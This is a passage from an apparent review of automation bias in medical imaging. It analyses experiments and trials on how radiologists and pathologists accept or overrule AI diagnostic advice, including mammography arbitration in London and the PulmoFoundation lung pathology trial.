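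Searching less of the image can also help readers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked readers' eye movements on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, readers looked at less of the breast but spent longer on the lesions, and their overall accuracy improved. Concentrating on the marked areas saves effort and helps readers find more cancers, as long as the marks are in the right places.

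Experience seems to protect readers better against false AI marks than against missing ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers saw brain scans with false AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI.

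The NHS readers were also experienced, yet they missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them. Research on computer-aided detection, an older generation of software that marked mammograms, found something similar. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study in which the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. An average over all readers would hide this difference. Relying on the software can lower good readers' sensitivity more because they would have found more of the unmarked cancers on their own.

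### How far pathologists move towards the AI's answer

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* reports that most studies of AI in pathology have not tested whether pathologists keep an independent judgement when the AI is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues did test this. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast and bowel cancer, first alone and then with AI. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The AI was a working model, and its errors arose naturally because the researchers had trained it on one set of breast cancer images and also used it on images from elsewhere. It was highly accurate on about half of the images.

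An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. Below that level, a sample contains too little tumour DNA for a common sequencing method, and the test may miss a mutation that would have guided treatment. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 67 crossed the 25% line in the direction of the AI's answer. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Those 38 cases, 7% of the 560, were counted as automation bias. The advice slightly increased the number of estimates on the wrong side of the line, but it reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

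Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer: 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. These errors were larger under pressure, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4, but chance could account for that difference because there were only 19 errors in each group and they varied widely. Better evidence comes from how far the experts moved towards the AI's answer across all their estimates.

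Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40%. The weight given to the advice is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.5, so the pathologist moved halfway to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 1 means adopting it completely, and a negative weight means moving away from it.

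A small weight can still change a decision. If the pathologist had moved only from 20% to 26%, the weight would be 0.15, but the estimate would have crossed the 25% threshold. Moving from 50% to 70% on advice of 90% has a weight of 0.5, but the decision stays the same because both estimates are above the threshold.

Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1:

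|final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The average was 0.51, with 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. This version of the formula ignores the direction of movement. If the pathologist in the example had reacted against the AI by lowering the estimate from 20% to 10%, the original formula would give −0.25, but this one gives about 0.17, as if the pathologist had moved slightly towards the AI. It also counts ordinary variation between two estimates made weeks apart as a response to advice, so 0.51 may be somewhat too high. A regression that takes direction into account gave the AI's answer a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate a weight of 0.55.

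Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a sensible strategy, so moving about halfway towards the AI's answer is not necessarily a bias. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice from others. It is more worrying that the experts also moved towards the AI's answer when it was further from the truth than their own, although they moved less in those cases. The most experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less than the others.

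### Why the rates differ so much

The experiments have produced figures from 7% to 80%, partly because they count different things.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong ratings by inexperienced radiologists | Readings with a wrong suggestion | 80% |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancers the median reader missed with AI | Cancers the AI missed | 61% |
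| Milan | Decisions that followed wrong advice shown first | Readings with altered advice | 36% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct first answers that became wrong | All estimates made with AI | 7% |

The 80% and 61% include mistakes that readers would have made anyway. The median NHS reader missed 29% of the same cancers without AI, so only the other 32 points of the 61% could be due to the AI's influence. The 7% counts only the 38 answers that changed from right to wrong, but as a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right. If, hypothetically, the experts had initially been right and the AI wrong in 140 of the 560, those 38 changes would be 27% of the cases in which wrong advice could have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

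The choice of denominator can change the rate even more within one study. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a trial of the lung pathology model PulmoFoundation. In 12 readings, pathologists who had been right without AI adopted its wrong output. Those 12 are 0.2% of all 5,264 assisted readings but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong. In 81 of those 120, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. That leaves at most 39 in which the pathologist had been right, and the 12 are at least 31% of those.

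The NHS readers did worse when the AI missed a cancer but not when it raised a false alarm, so a single rate covering both kinds of error would depend mainly on how many of each the researchers included.

Invented errors may also involve easier cases than real ones. Researchers can attach a wrong suggestion to a mammogram that most radiologists would otherwise rate correctly, so the suggestion can mislead many of them. Real systems more often fail on cases that people also find hard. Wrong advice on those cases changes fewer answers, because fewer radiologists would have been right without it, but they may catch just as small a share of the AI's errors.

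Some answers would have changed from right to wrong without any advice. A pathologist who estimates 24% one week may estimate 27% two weeks later. The NHS experiment also compared two rounds of reading, six weeks apart. A control group that read the cases twice without AI would show how many answers change anyway.

### Differences between planted and real errors

The AI makes errors far more often in these experiments than in practice. It was wrong in 30% of the main set in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and in 47% of the NHS set. Sánchez therefore treats such studies as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as estimates of how large the effect is in routine screening. Readers who notice many errors should become more suspicious, as people did in the letter-search experiments of Matzen and colleagues, so the measured catch rates are probably higher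 than they would be in practice. The difference may be modest, though, because readers can only lose trust over errors they recognise.

Cancer is also far more common than in routine screening, so the low-prevalence effect should be weaker. The NHS readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked alone. In the evaluation of Google's software by Kelly and colleagues, human readers had found only about 23% of the cancers that the AI missed, although some of those cancers were invisible at the time.

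If AI reduced readers' detection of the cancers it missed by the same proportion as in the NHS experiment, their detection rate would fall from 23% to about 13%. The AI's influence would then cause readers to miss ten more of every 100 such cancers, instead of 32 more, but they would also catch far fewer of the 100 than the experiment suggests. The experiment may therefore exaggerate both the harm done by the AI's influence and the protection that a human reader offers.

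No patient is at stake in these experiments, and it is less certain which way this biases the results. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, so radiologists might check the AI's output more carefully when a real woman could be harmed. But people who know that researchers are scoring them may also concentrate harder than they would at the end of a long list of routine cases. This may partly explain the better results in the laboratory session run by Evans and colleagues.

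Clinicians in the experiments also lacked some of the help available in a hospital. The pathologists in the tumour cell experiment had no clinical background on the patients, and in screening a second reader might find a cancer that the first had missed. Both would raise the catch rate in practice, but familiarity with the software could lower it. The NHS readers had little experience of using AI, and Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned in an editorial that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice if its performance declined after an update.

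Overall accuracy in a set with planted errors is a poor guide to whether the AI would help in practice, because the researchers chose how often it was wrong. Suppose readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on cancers the AI misses, as in the NHS experiment. If the AI flags 26 cancers and misses 14, sensitivity on the flagged cancers would have to rise by about 17 points to compensate. If it flagged 80% of cancers, a rise of 8 points would be enough. The same software could therefore lower readers' overall sensitivity in the experiment but raise it in a screening service.

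None of these experiments involved rare tumours, but the objection that errors are unrealistically common is weaker for such tumours. The thymic classifier named the wrong subtype in 22% of cases, not far below the 30% of recommendations that were altered in Milan. A pathologist who has never seen a thymic tumour may also be more like the inexperienced radiologists, who caught only a fifth of the wrong suggestions, than like the experts. The comparison is loose, because that pathologist might recognise the limits of their knowledge and send the slide to a reference centre, a decision that an experiment collecting only ratings cannot detect.

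## Tests of ways to keep reviewers independent

Researchers have tried several ways of making clinicians less likely to follow wrong advice, such as showing how the AI reached its answer or hiding that answer until the clinician has recorded an opinion. A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious will raise their catch rate, but they will also overrule more correct outputs. If a remedy raises the catch rate by Δ*c* and the wrongful override rate by Δ*s*, the formula given earlier implies that overall accuracy improves only if

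Δ*c*/Δ*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the AI's accuracy. When the AI is wrong in half of the cases, as in some of these experiments, the catch rate only has to rise by more than the override rate. When the AI is 98% accurate, it has to rise 49 times as much. General suspicion can therefore look far more useful in an experiment than it would be in a hospital.

### Heat maps, similar cases and written reasons

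An explanation should help a reviewer notice when the AI has relied on the wrong part of an image, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms with a suggested rating for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists saw only the suggestions, some could also open a heat map, and others could open a heat map and a chart of the features that had supposedly influenced the AI. The groups did not differ significantly in errors or reading time.

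Across the whole study, the catch rate was 28% and the wrongful override rate was 22%, a ratio of about 1.3. The radiologists needed a ratio of 2.75 to improve on the suggestions. They opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where they had one but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so the study barely tested the chart. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand, so a real model's maps might have worked differently. Heat maps seemed to help in the Milan experiment, but practice may have contributed to the improvement.

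*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) found that more explanation could make clinicians less accurate. In the study, 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. When they saw only the AI's classification, they were right about 74% of the time. Adding probabilities made no difference, but adding the tumour's estimated location lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points. The most detailed version, which also marked areas of high and low confidence, lowered accuracy by a similar amount, and decisions took about 50% longer.

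All the clinicians went through the versions in the same order, with ten images for each, so tiredness or harder images may have caused some of the decline. The results also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether the extra detail led clinicians to accept more errors or reject more correct answers.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did separate the two. They asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, with help from an AI that was right on ten of every 12 images. The table shows how much each display changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

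| Shown with the AI's prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People followed the AI most when it gave a written explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong. Sánchez was concerned that fluent, assured language could increase automation bias, and these results support that concern for people without medical training. But because the AI was usually right, written explanations also produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points versus 4.8 for the confidence score alone. By these figures, they would remain ahead as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

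Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care doctors to name skin diseases from photographs. One of the four main diseases was cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI and 33% with it, and wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe the doctors as resilient, but their accuracy without AI was already so low that wrong advice could not have lowered it much.

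The AI was right in about 79% of the doctors' cases, so the doctors must have put a different diagnosis first in more than half of the cases it got right. They could list three diagnoses, and one of the three was correct in about 60% of cases, so they did not always dismiss the AI's answer completely. Even so, the results are only weak evidence that doctors can tell good advice from bad.

Clinicians performed best when the AI gave no explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which covers the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the earlier version, the AI's prediction alone raised doctors' accuracy by about eight points more than written explanations did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

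The form of a written explanation may matter as much as whether there is one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, compared several formats in an experiment with 2,020 assessments by radiologists. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning helped most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Perhaps this is because they can check individual steps against the image, whereas a list gives them little to check.

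Explanations that use specialists' own terms have also had some success. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reported improved accuracy in an eye-tracking study. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that such explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust more than conventional AI did, which helps only if the AI is right.

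A persuasive explanation is particularly hard to challenge when the tumour is rare. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a case of solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. A language model misidentified it as a synovial sarcoma, a different, malignant tumour, and gave a plausible account of the scan. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often readers accept such errors.

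### Training

Training could teach clinicians what kinds of mistakes AI makes and how to check for them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group in Lahore tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. It covered how language models work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written general medical cases, with no cancer images, and received advice from GPT-4o that they were free to ignore. Half received sound advice throughout, and the other half received advice with serious errors in three of the six cases.

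About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given wrong advice in three of their six cases. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. If the second group did as well as the first on its three cases with sound advice, it must have been right about 62% of the time on the other three.

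That estimated catch rate is much higher than the 28% among radiologists in the mammogram pilot, but the tasks are too different to conclude from this that training helped. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows only that training did not remove the problem. A test of the training itself would need an untrained group for comparison, and would also have to measure whether trained doctors reject more good advice.

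Shorter lessons have had little measurable effect. In a second part of the mammogram pilot, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, while another group saw no video. Errors did not differ significantly between the groups. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* also found that different introductory tutorials had no significant effect on how radiologists used AI when looking for lung nodules on CT scans.

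Radiologists can't tell from a general warning about AI mistakes which outputs are wrong, so they don't know in advance which cases need extra time. The warning may still prompt them to look longer, and radiologists in the mammogram pilot were more accurate on cases where they spent more than the average time. When they consulted a wrong AI suggestion and still reached the correct rating, they took 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds for all cases.

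### Confidence scores and warning lights

A confidence score for each case could direct clinicians' attention to the AI outputs most likely to be wrong. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) examined this in the breast ultrasound experiment reported in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. When the AI gave its answer a probability below 90%, clinicians agreed with it less and took about 50% longer than they did without a score. A warning should have these effects, provided that low scores reliably identify errors.

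Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high scores led clinicians to rely too much on the AI. Their evidence is a fall in accuracy of only 1.5 points, which they report as statistically significant. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points after low scores, but they report that fall as not significant, although the two estimates should be about equally precise. The two significance values may have been swapped, so the claim about high scores needs confirmation.

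*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger warning on 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors again worked through six general written cases without cancer images, and ChatGPT-5.1's advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a rating of its advice and a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models.

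The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the better results for any remedy, but the score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so the doctors might have caught more errors, accepted more good advice, or both. Doctors can read the light in a moment, but may spend much longer on a case if they respond to a red one.

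The light also gave doctors more than a reminder to be careful, because it reflected the outputs of three other models. It works only if those models don't make the same mistake as the first. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make them too. Real errors might be harder to detect this way, since models trained on similar data can fail on the same cases. For a rare cancer, several models may have been trained on the same small public archive and could all give the same wrong diagnosis a green light.

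### Keeping the AI's result on file

A reviewer may accept wrong advice because disagreeing seems risky. If a radiologist dismisses a shadow that the AI flagged and it proves to be cancer, the record will show that the radiologist overruled a correct warning. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether the prospect of such a record affects decisions.

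Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The researchers made up the AI's results and deliberately made 12 of them wrong, with four cancers labeled normal and eight healthy patients labeled abnormal. In some sessions they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that they would be deleted. In the last session, a box marked each area that the AI flagged as suspicious. The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had partly seen through the cover story, from the analysis.

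| Session | Missed cancers when the AI said normal | False alarms when the AI said abnormal | Right on all 12 cases (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% | 65% |
| Results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% | 32% |
| Results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% | 37% |
| Results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% | 39% |

The last column combines the published rates for the four missed cancers and eight false alarms. With AI, it is the catch rate.

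In one experiment, radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they believed the AI's results would be deleted rather than kept. The difference was statistically significant but small, about two of 40 readings. They also missed fewer cancers, though that difference could be due to chance. The experiment could not recreate the fear of a lawsuit, so a permanent record might have a larger effect in a hospital.

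Dratsch suggested that accountability could make radiologists check AI more carefully. Being accountable for the diagnosis does give them a reason to look again, but these results suggest that they also have a reason to agree with the software if they expect criticism for contradicting it. Deleting the AI's output would remove that pressure, but it would also prevent the hospital from measuring the catch rate. The hospital might instead keep the output outside the patient's record for audits.

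Boxes seem more promising. They were associated with radiologists catching more of the cancers that the AI had missed, as well as more of those it had found. It is less clear why boxes would help with the missed cancers, because the AI drew none on those images. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for images without boxes.

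Radiologists may also have missed fewer cancers because they remembered some of the X-rays, since the session with boxes was always the last of the four. The fall in missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% also represents only two or three of 20 readings. A larger trial that varied the order could show, at little expense, whether the boxes caused the fall.

### Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's

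People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If clinicians record their own diagnosis before the AI's output appears, they should anchor on their own reading of the image instead.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters when reviewers see the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional opinion. The table shows the results for abnormalities on which radiologists usually agree, where the reference standard is most reliable.

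| | AI shown from the start | Opinion recorded first |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 62% | 66% |
| Wrongful override rate | 4% | 6% |

Recording an opinion first raised the catch rate by four percentage points and the wrongful override rate by two. Because the AI was 94% accurate across all the abnormalities, the catch rate would have had to rise about 16 times as much as the override rate for the extra corrections to offset the extra wrongful overrides. If the AI was equally accurate here, reviewers would correct 24 more errors in every 10,000 judgements but wrongly override 188 more correct outputs. The changes in both rates could be due to chance because the study was so small.

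Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's output did not noticeably slow the radiologists, who averaged about 190 seconds per image either way. But those who did so revised only 5% of the judgements in which they had disagreed with the AI, so its output could rarely mislead or help them. The order also made almost no difference when the AI flagged abnormalities that needed urgent care, possibly because the radiologists examined those more carefully anyway.

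Other readers have been more willing to revise their opinions. In the CT study of lung nodules, radiologists also read the scans before seeing the AI's output, then changed which nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, adding nodules in 23 of those 27. With mammograms, the readers studied by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues mostly withdrew their own flags, including many for real cancers. An independent first reading therefore does not prevent radiologists from abandoning a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's output.

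In the skin disease experiment, Xu and colleagues found no difference in final accuracy whether the AI or the doctor went first. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, and found more of them when the AI went first, especially among doctors who saw written explanations. But each doctor saw only two or three wrong predictions, and one who could not diagnose those cases anyway would have counted as deferential without being influenced by the AI.

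Everett and colleagues found some advantages to showing doctors the AI's opinion first, in a trial that used general written cases and planted no errors. Overall scores were similar, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They took 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for those who gave their own opinion first. The gap widened to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

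The AI in that trial, a language model, could also be anchored, because it normally received the doctor's answer when the doctor went first. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An image classifier that receives only the scan would not have this problem, but a hospital using a language model should withhold the clinician's opinion until the model has produced its own diagnoses.

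*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies of software that looks for nodules on chest CT scans. Radiologists read faster when they could see the software's results from the start, but performance was minimally worse than when they read the scan first. The small improvement from reading the scan first might justify the extra time for a difficult biopsy but not for every scan in a busy screening service.

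Reviewers can be too independent of AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Giving them more information about the patient did improve it. A rule that made those radiologists trust the AI even less would probably have made the results worse.

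A reviewer may be unable to form a useful first opinion on a rare cancer. A pathologist who has never seen a thymic tumour could still record "unable to classify" before opening the AI's answer, and the hospital could send every such case to a reference centre. None of these trials tested that rule, but it would catch some cases in which the pathologist might otherwise trust a confident answer from the software and not seek a second opinion.

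## Studies in which clinicians accept or overrule the AI

In the studies below, researchers recorded whether clinicians accepted or overruled an AI's real mistakes, rather than errors planted for the study. They used stored images, so no patient's care depended on the answers.

### Arbitration at two London screening centres

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography software with human arbitrators. Kelly and colleagues had only simulated the stage before arbitration, where the AI appeared to find many cancers earlier than people did.

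The researchers selected 50,000 women from two NHS centres. They excluded 4,354 whose images the software could not handle, for instance because of breast implants, and 44 with unclear records, which left 45,602. They built two versions of double reading from the same mammograms. The human arm used the first and second readers' original decisions. In the AI arm, the software replaced the second reader.

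One centre arbitrates only disagreements, and the other arbitrates every proposed recall. When a case in either arm met its centre's rule for arbitration, two of the study's 22 readers examined it together and agreed on a decision. They made 3,449 decisions in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. They could consult any earlier mammograms. The AI's findings appeared as boxes on the images, without scores.

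The table shows the results, with a woman counted as recalled before arbitration if either reader flagged her.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
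| Sensitivity, all cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The final sensitivity of 49.2% is low mainly because the researchers, like Kelly and colleagues, counted every cancer detected within 39 months, and more than half of the 723 were detected after the original screen. Repeating all of the original recall decisions would have found 352 of the 723, a sensitivity of 48.7%. The 100% in the human arm is artificial, because a cancer could count as found at the original screen only if a reader had flagged it.

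After arbitration, the AI arm's sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher than the human arm's, a difference that could be due to chance, and its specificity was 0.3 points higher. The AI arm met the study's target of being no more than five points worse on either measure.

The percentages in the table imply that, before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 124 of the interval and next-screen cancers, which would otherwise surface later, compared with 51 in the human arm. Arbitration reduced these totals to 31 and 21, cutting the AI arm's lead from 73 cancers to ten. Warren and colleagues concluded that using the AI did not lead to earlier detection.

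### The cancers that arbitrators dismissed

Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged. Of these, 13 had cancers that the service had found at the original screen, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next screen.

An AI can be right that a woman has cancer but mark the wrong place. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of these, all of the AI's boxes were on other tissue. Clinicians who dismissed those boxes were right about the marked tissue, but the women went home with cancer as a result. In another 24 cases, the AI marked only the cancer. In 20, it marked the cancer and other areas, and in the remaining four it marked one of the woman's cancers but missed another.

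The extra false boxes may have made the AI look unreliable. The dismissed cases averaged 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Arbitrators said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the dismissed cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm.

Earlier mammograms may have contributed to the wrongful dismissal of these women's cases. About 75% of the dismissed cases had earlier images, compared with half of all arbitrations in the AI arm, and the arbitrators said the images had influenced their decision in about two-thirds of the cases that had them. Warren and colleagues suggest that the readers may have seen no change since the previous screen and felt reassured. They may also have discounted the AI because they knew it had no access to the earlier images. Extra information can therefore lead a reviewer to overrule the AI wrongly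 as well as to correct it.

Arbitrators were much better at removing false alarms. They overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms (74%). But the published percentages imply that the AI also flagged about 105 of the interval and next-screen cancers, and arbitrators dismissed 80 of those (76%). They therefore overruled correct flags on these cancers about as often as false alarms. They dismissed only about 4% of the AI's correct flags on cancers that the original readers had found.

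The arbitrators' review of the AI's flags may still have done more good than harm. They removed about 25 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed, so the review was beneficial overall if one missed cancer is less harmful than 25 needless recalls. Excluding the 36 cases in which the AI had marked the wrong place raises the ratio to about 40. Even this may understate the benefit of arbitration, since an assessment clinic might not have found some of the very early cancers.

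### Correcting flags and finding missed cancers

Arbitrators can dismiss the AI's flags, but they see a cancer that the AI missed only if the first reader has flagged it. By the same estimates, the AI missed about 286 of the 723 cancers. The first reader and the arbitrators together caught about 12 of these (4%), compared with 74% of the AI's false alarms. Many of the 286 could not have been visible, but even of the 20 or so that the original service had found, only about six were still flagged after arbitration.

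Considered together as the AI's reviewer, the first reader and the arbitrators caught about 68% of its errors and wrongly overrode about 1.7% of its correct decisions. Their review raised accuracy from 92.5% for the AI alone to 96.0%. The first rate was 40 times the second, well above the 12 times needed for review to improve on an AI this accurate.

However, accuracy would have been 98.4% if nobody had been recalled. The review that raised accuracy also reduced the number of cancers flagged from about 437 to 356.

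When AI replaced the second reader, human readings fell by half, or by 46% after allowing for the women whose images the AI could not read. Arbitrations rose by 53% overall and more than doubled, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time would fall by about 40%. Readers would spend a larger share of the remaining time judging flagged cases, and 93% of the arbitrated cases in the study did not involve cancer.

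Several features of the study could change in routine use. Most readers said afterwards that they only "somewhat trusted" the AI, and none received feedback on which of its flags were correct. Warren and colleagues suggest giving readers this feedback, adding a confidence value to each box and letting the software compare earlier images. They also raise the possibility of sending cases with very high scores straight to recall. This would stop readers from overruling some correct flags, but it would also stop them from sparing women recall when a high-scoring flag is false.

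### Second readers checking an AI or a colleague

The London arbitrators could tell which opinion came from the software, so the study does not show whether they would have responded differently to the same opinion from a person. Sossavi and colleagues examined this in Strasbourg by randomly varying whether an AI or a person read first and whether the second reader knew which it was.

The study included 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI supplied the first readings, and four other radiologists then reviewed every case. The second readers saw the first reader's marks as plain boxes, whatever their source, and could confirm them, remove them or add their own. For half of the cases, the researchers told the second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist.

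After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the AI, rather than a colleague, had read first (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). The researchers describe second readers as about twice as likely to correct an AI's error as a colleague's, but doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. If second readers corrected 40% of a colleague's errors, for example, doubled odds would mean correcting 57% of the AI's.

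Sossavi and colleagues take this to mean that second readers scrutinised the AI more closely. But the adjustment does not account for how obvious the errors were. Second readers removed the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications in 63% of cases, but those on benign masses in only 21% of cases. Large calcifications are often easy to recognise as harmless, and a radiologist reading first might seldom flag them. The AI's errors may therefore have been easier to correct than a first radiologist's, even if second readers checked both equally carefully.

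The effect of disclosure is better evidence about the readers' attitudes, because the researchers assigned it at random. Second readers made corrections in 19.1% of readings when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a human, and in 13.6% when they did not. The study's abstract attributes the increase to learning that the first reader was an AI, but its results section describes the effect of learning the first reader's identity in either case. Disclosure also raised the odds of a correct final decision, so the additional corrections were not indiscriminate. The result is worth repeating in a larger study because disclosure takes almost no effort.

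Despite the extra corrections, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The AI alone was 74.0% accurate, compared with about 84.5% for the radiologists, mainly because it produced more false alarms. Review removed some of these, but not enough to make up the difference.

Review also seems to have increased cancer detection less when the AI had read first. Sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.7% when a radiologist had read first, but only from 83.6% to 85.2% when the AI had. The difference between these gains is only about ten readings, so it could be due to chance. Second readers dismissed 13 correct flags, all of which the abstract attributes to the AI. As in London, people were better at removing the AI's false alarms than at increasing the number of cancers found.

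The study's published counts give the first readings a combined accuracy of 74.7%, but it should have been about 79%, because the AI and the radiologists each supplied about half of them. The catch and override rates calculated from those counts are therefore approximate. The readers were also far more willing to recall women than a screening service would be. Weighted to a normal cancer rate, their decisions would mean recalling 208 women per 1,000 after an AI reading and 168 after a radiologist's, compared with about 40 for the London arbitrators.

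### Eight pathologists with PulmoFoundation

Pathologists reviewing an AI's diagnosis often have to name a disease, such as a rare tumour, rather than decide whether to recall someone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a crossover trial of this kind of review, in which eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without the AI model PulmoFoundation.

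Four of the pathologists had more than five years of experience in chest pathology and four had less. The developers randomly chose half of each group to begin with the AI, and everyone switched after a four-week break. In the AI sessions, the pathologists saw the software's diagnosis beside the slides, without a confidence score or heat map. They had no time limit for any case.

The cases covered four questions. For 129 biopsies, the pathologists decided whether a cancer had started in the lung or spread there. They classified 99 frozen sections, which are tissue samples examined during surgery, as benign or malignant. For another 270 cases, they decided whether the cancer was adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, and for the remaining 160 they judged where the cancer had originated.

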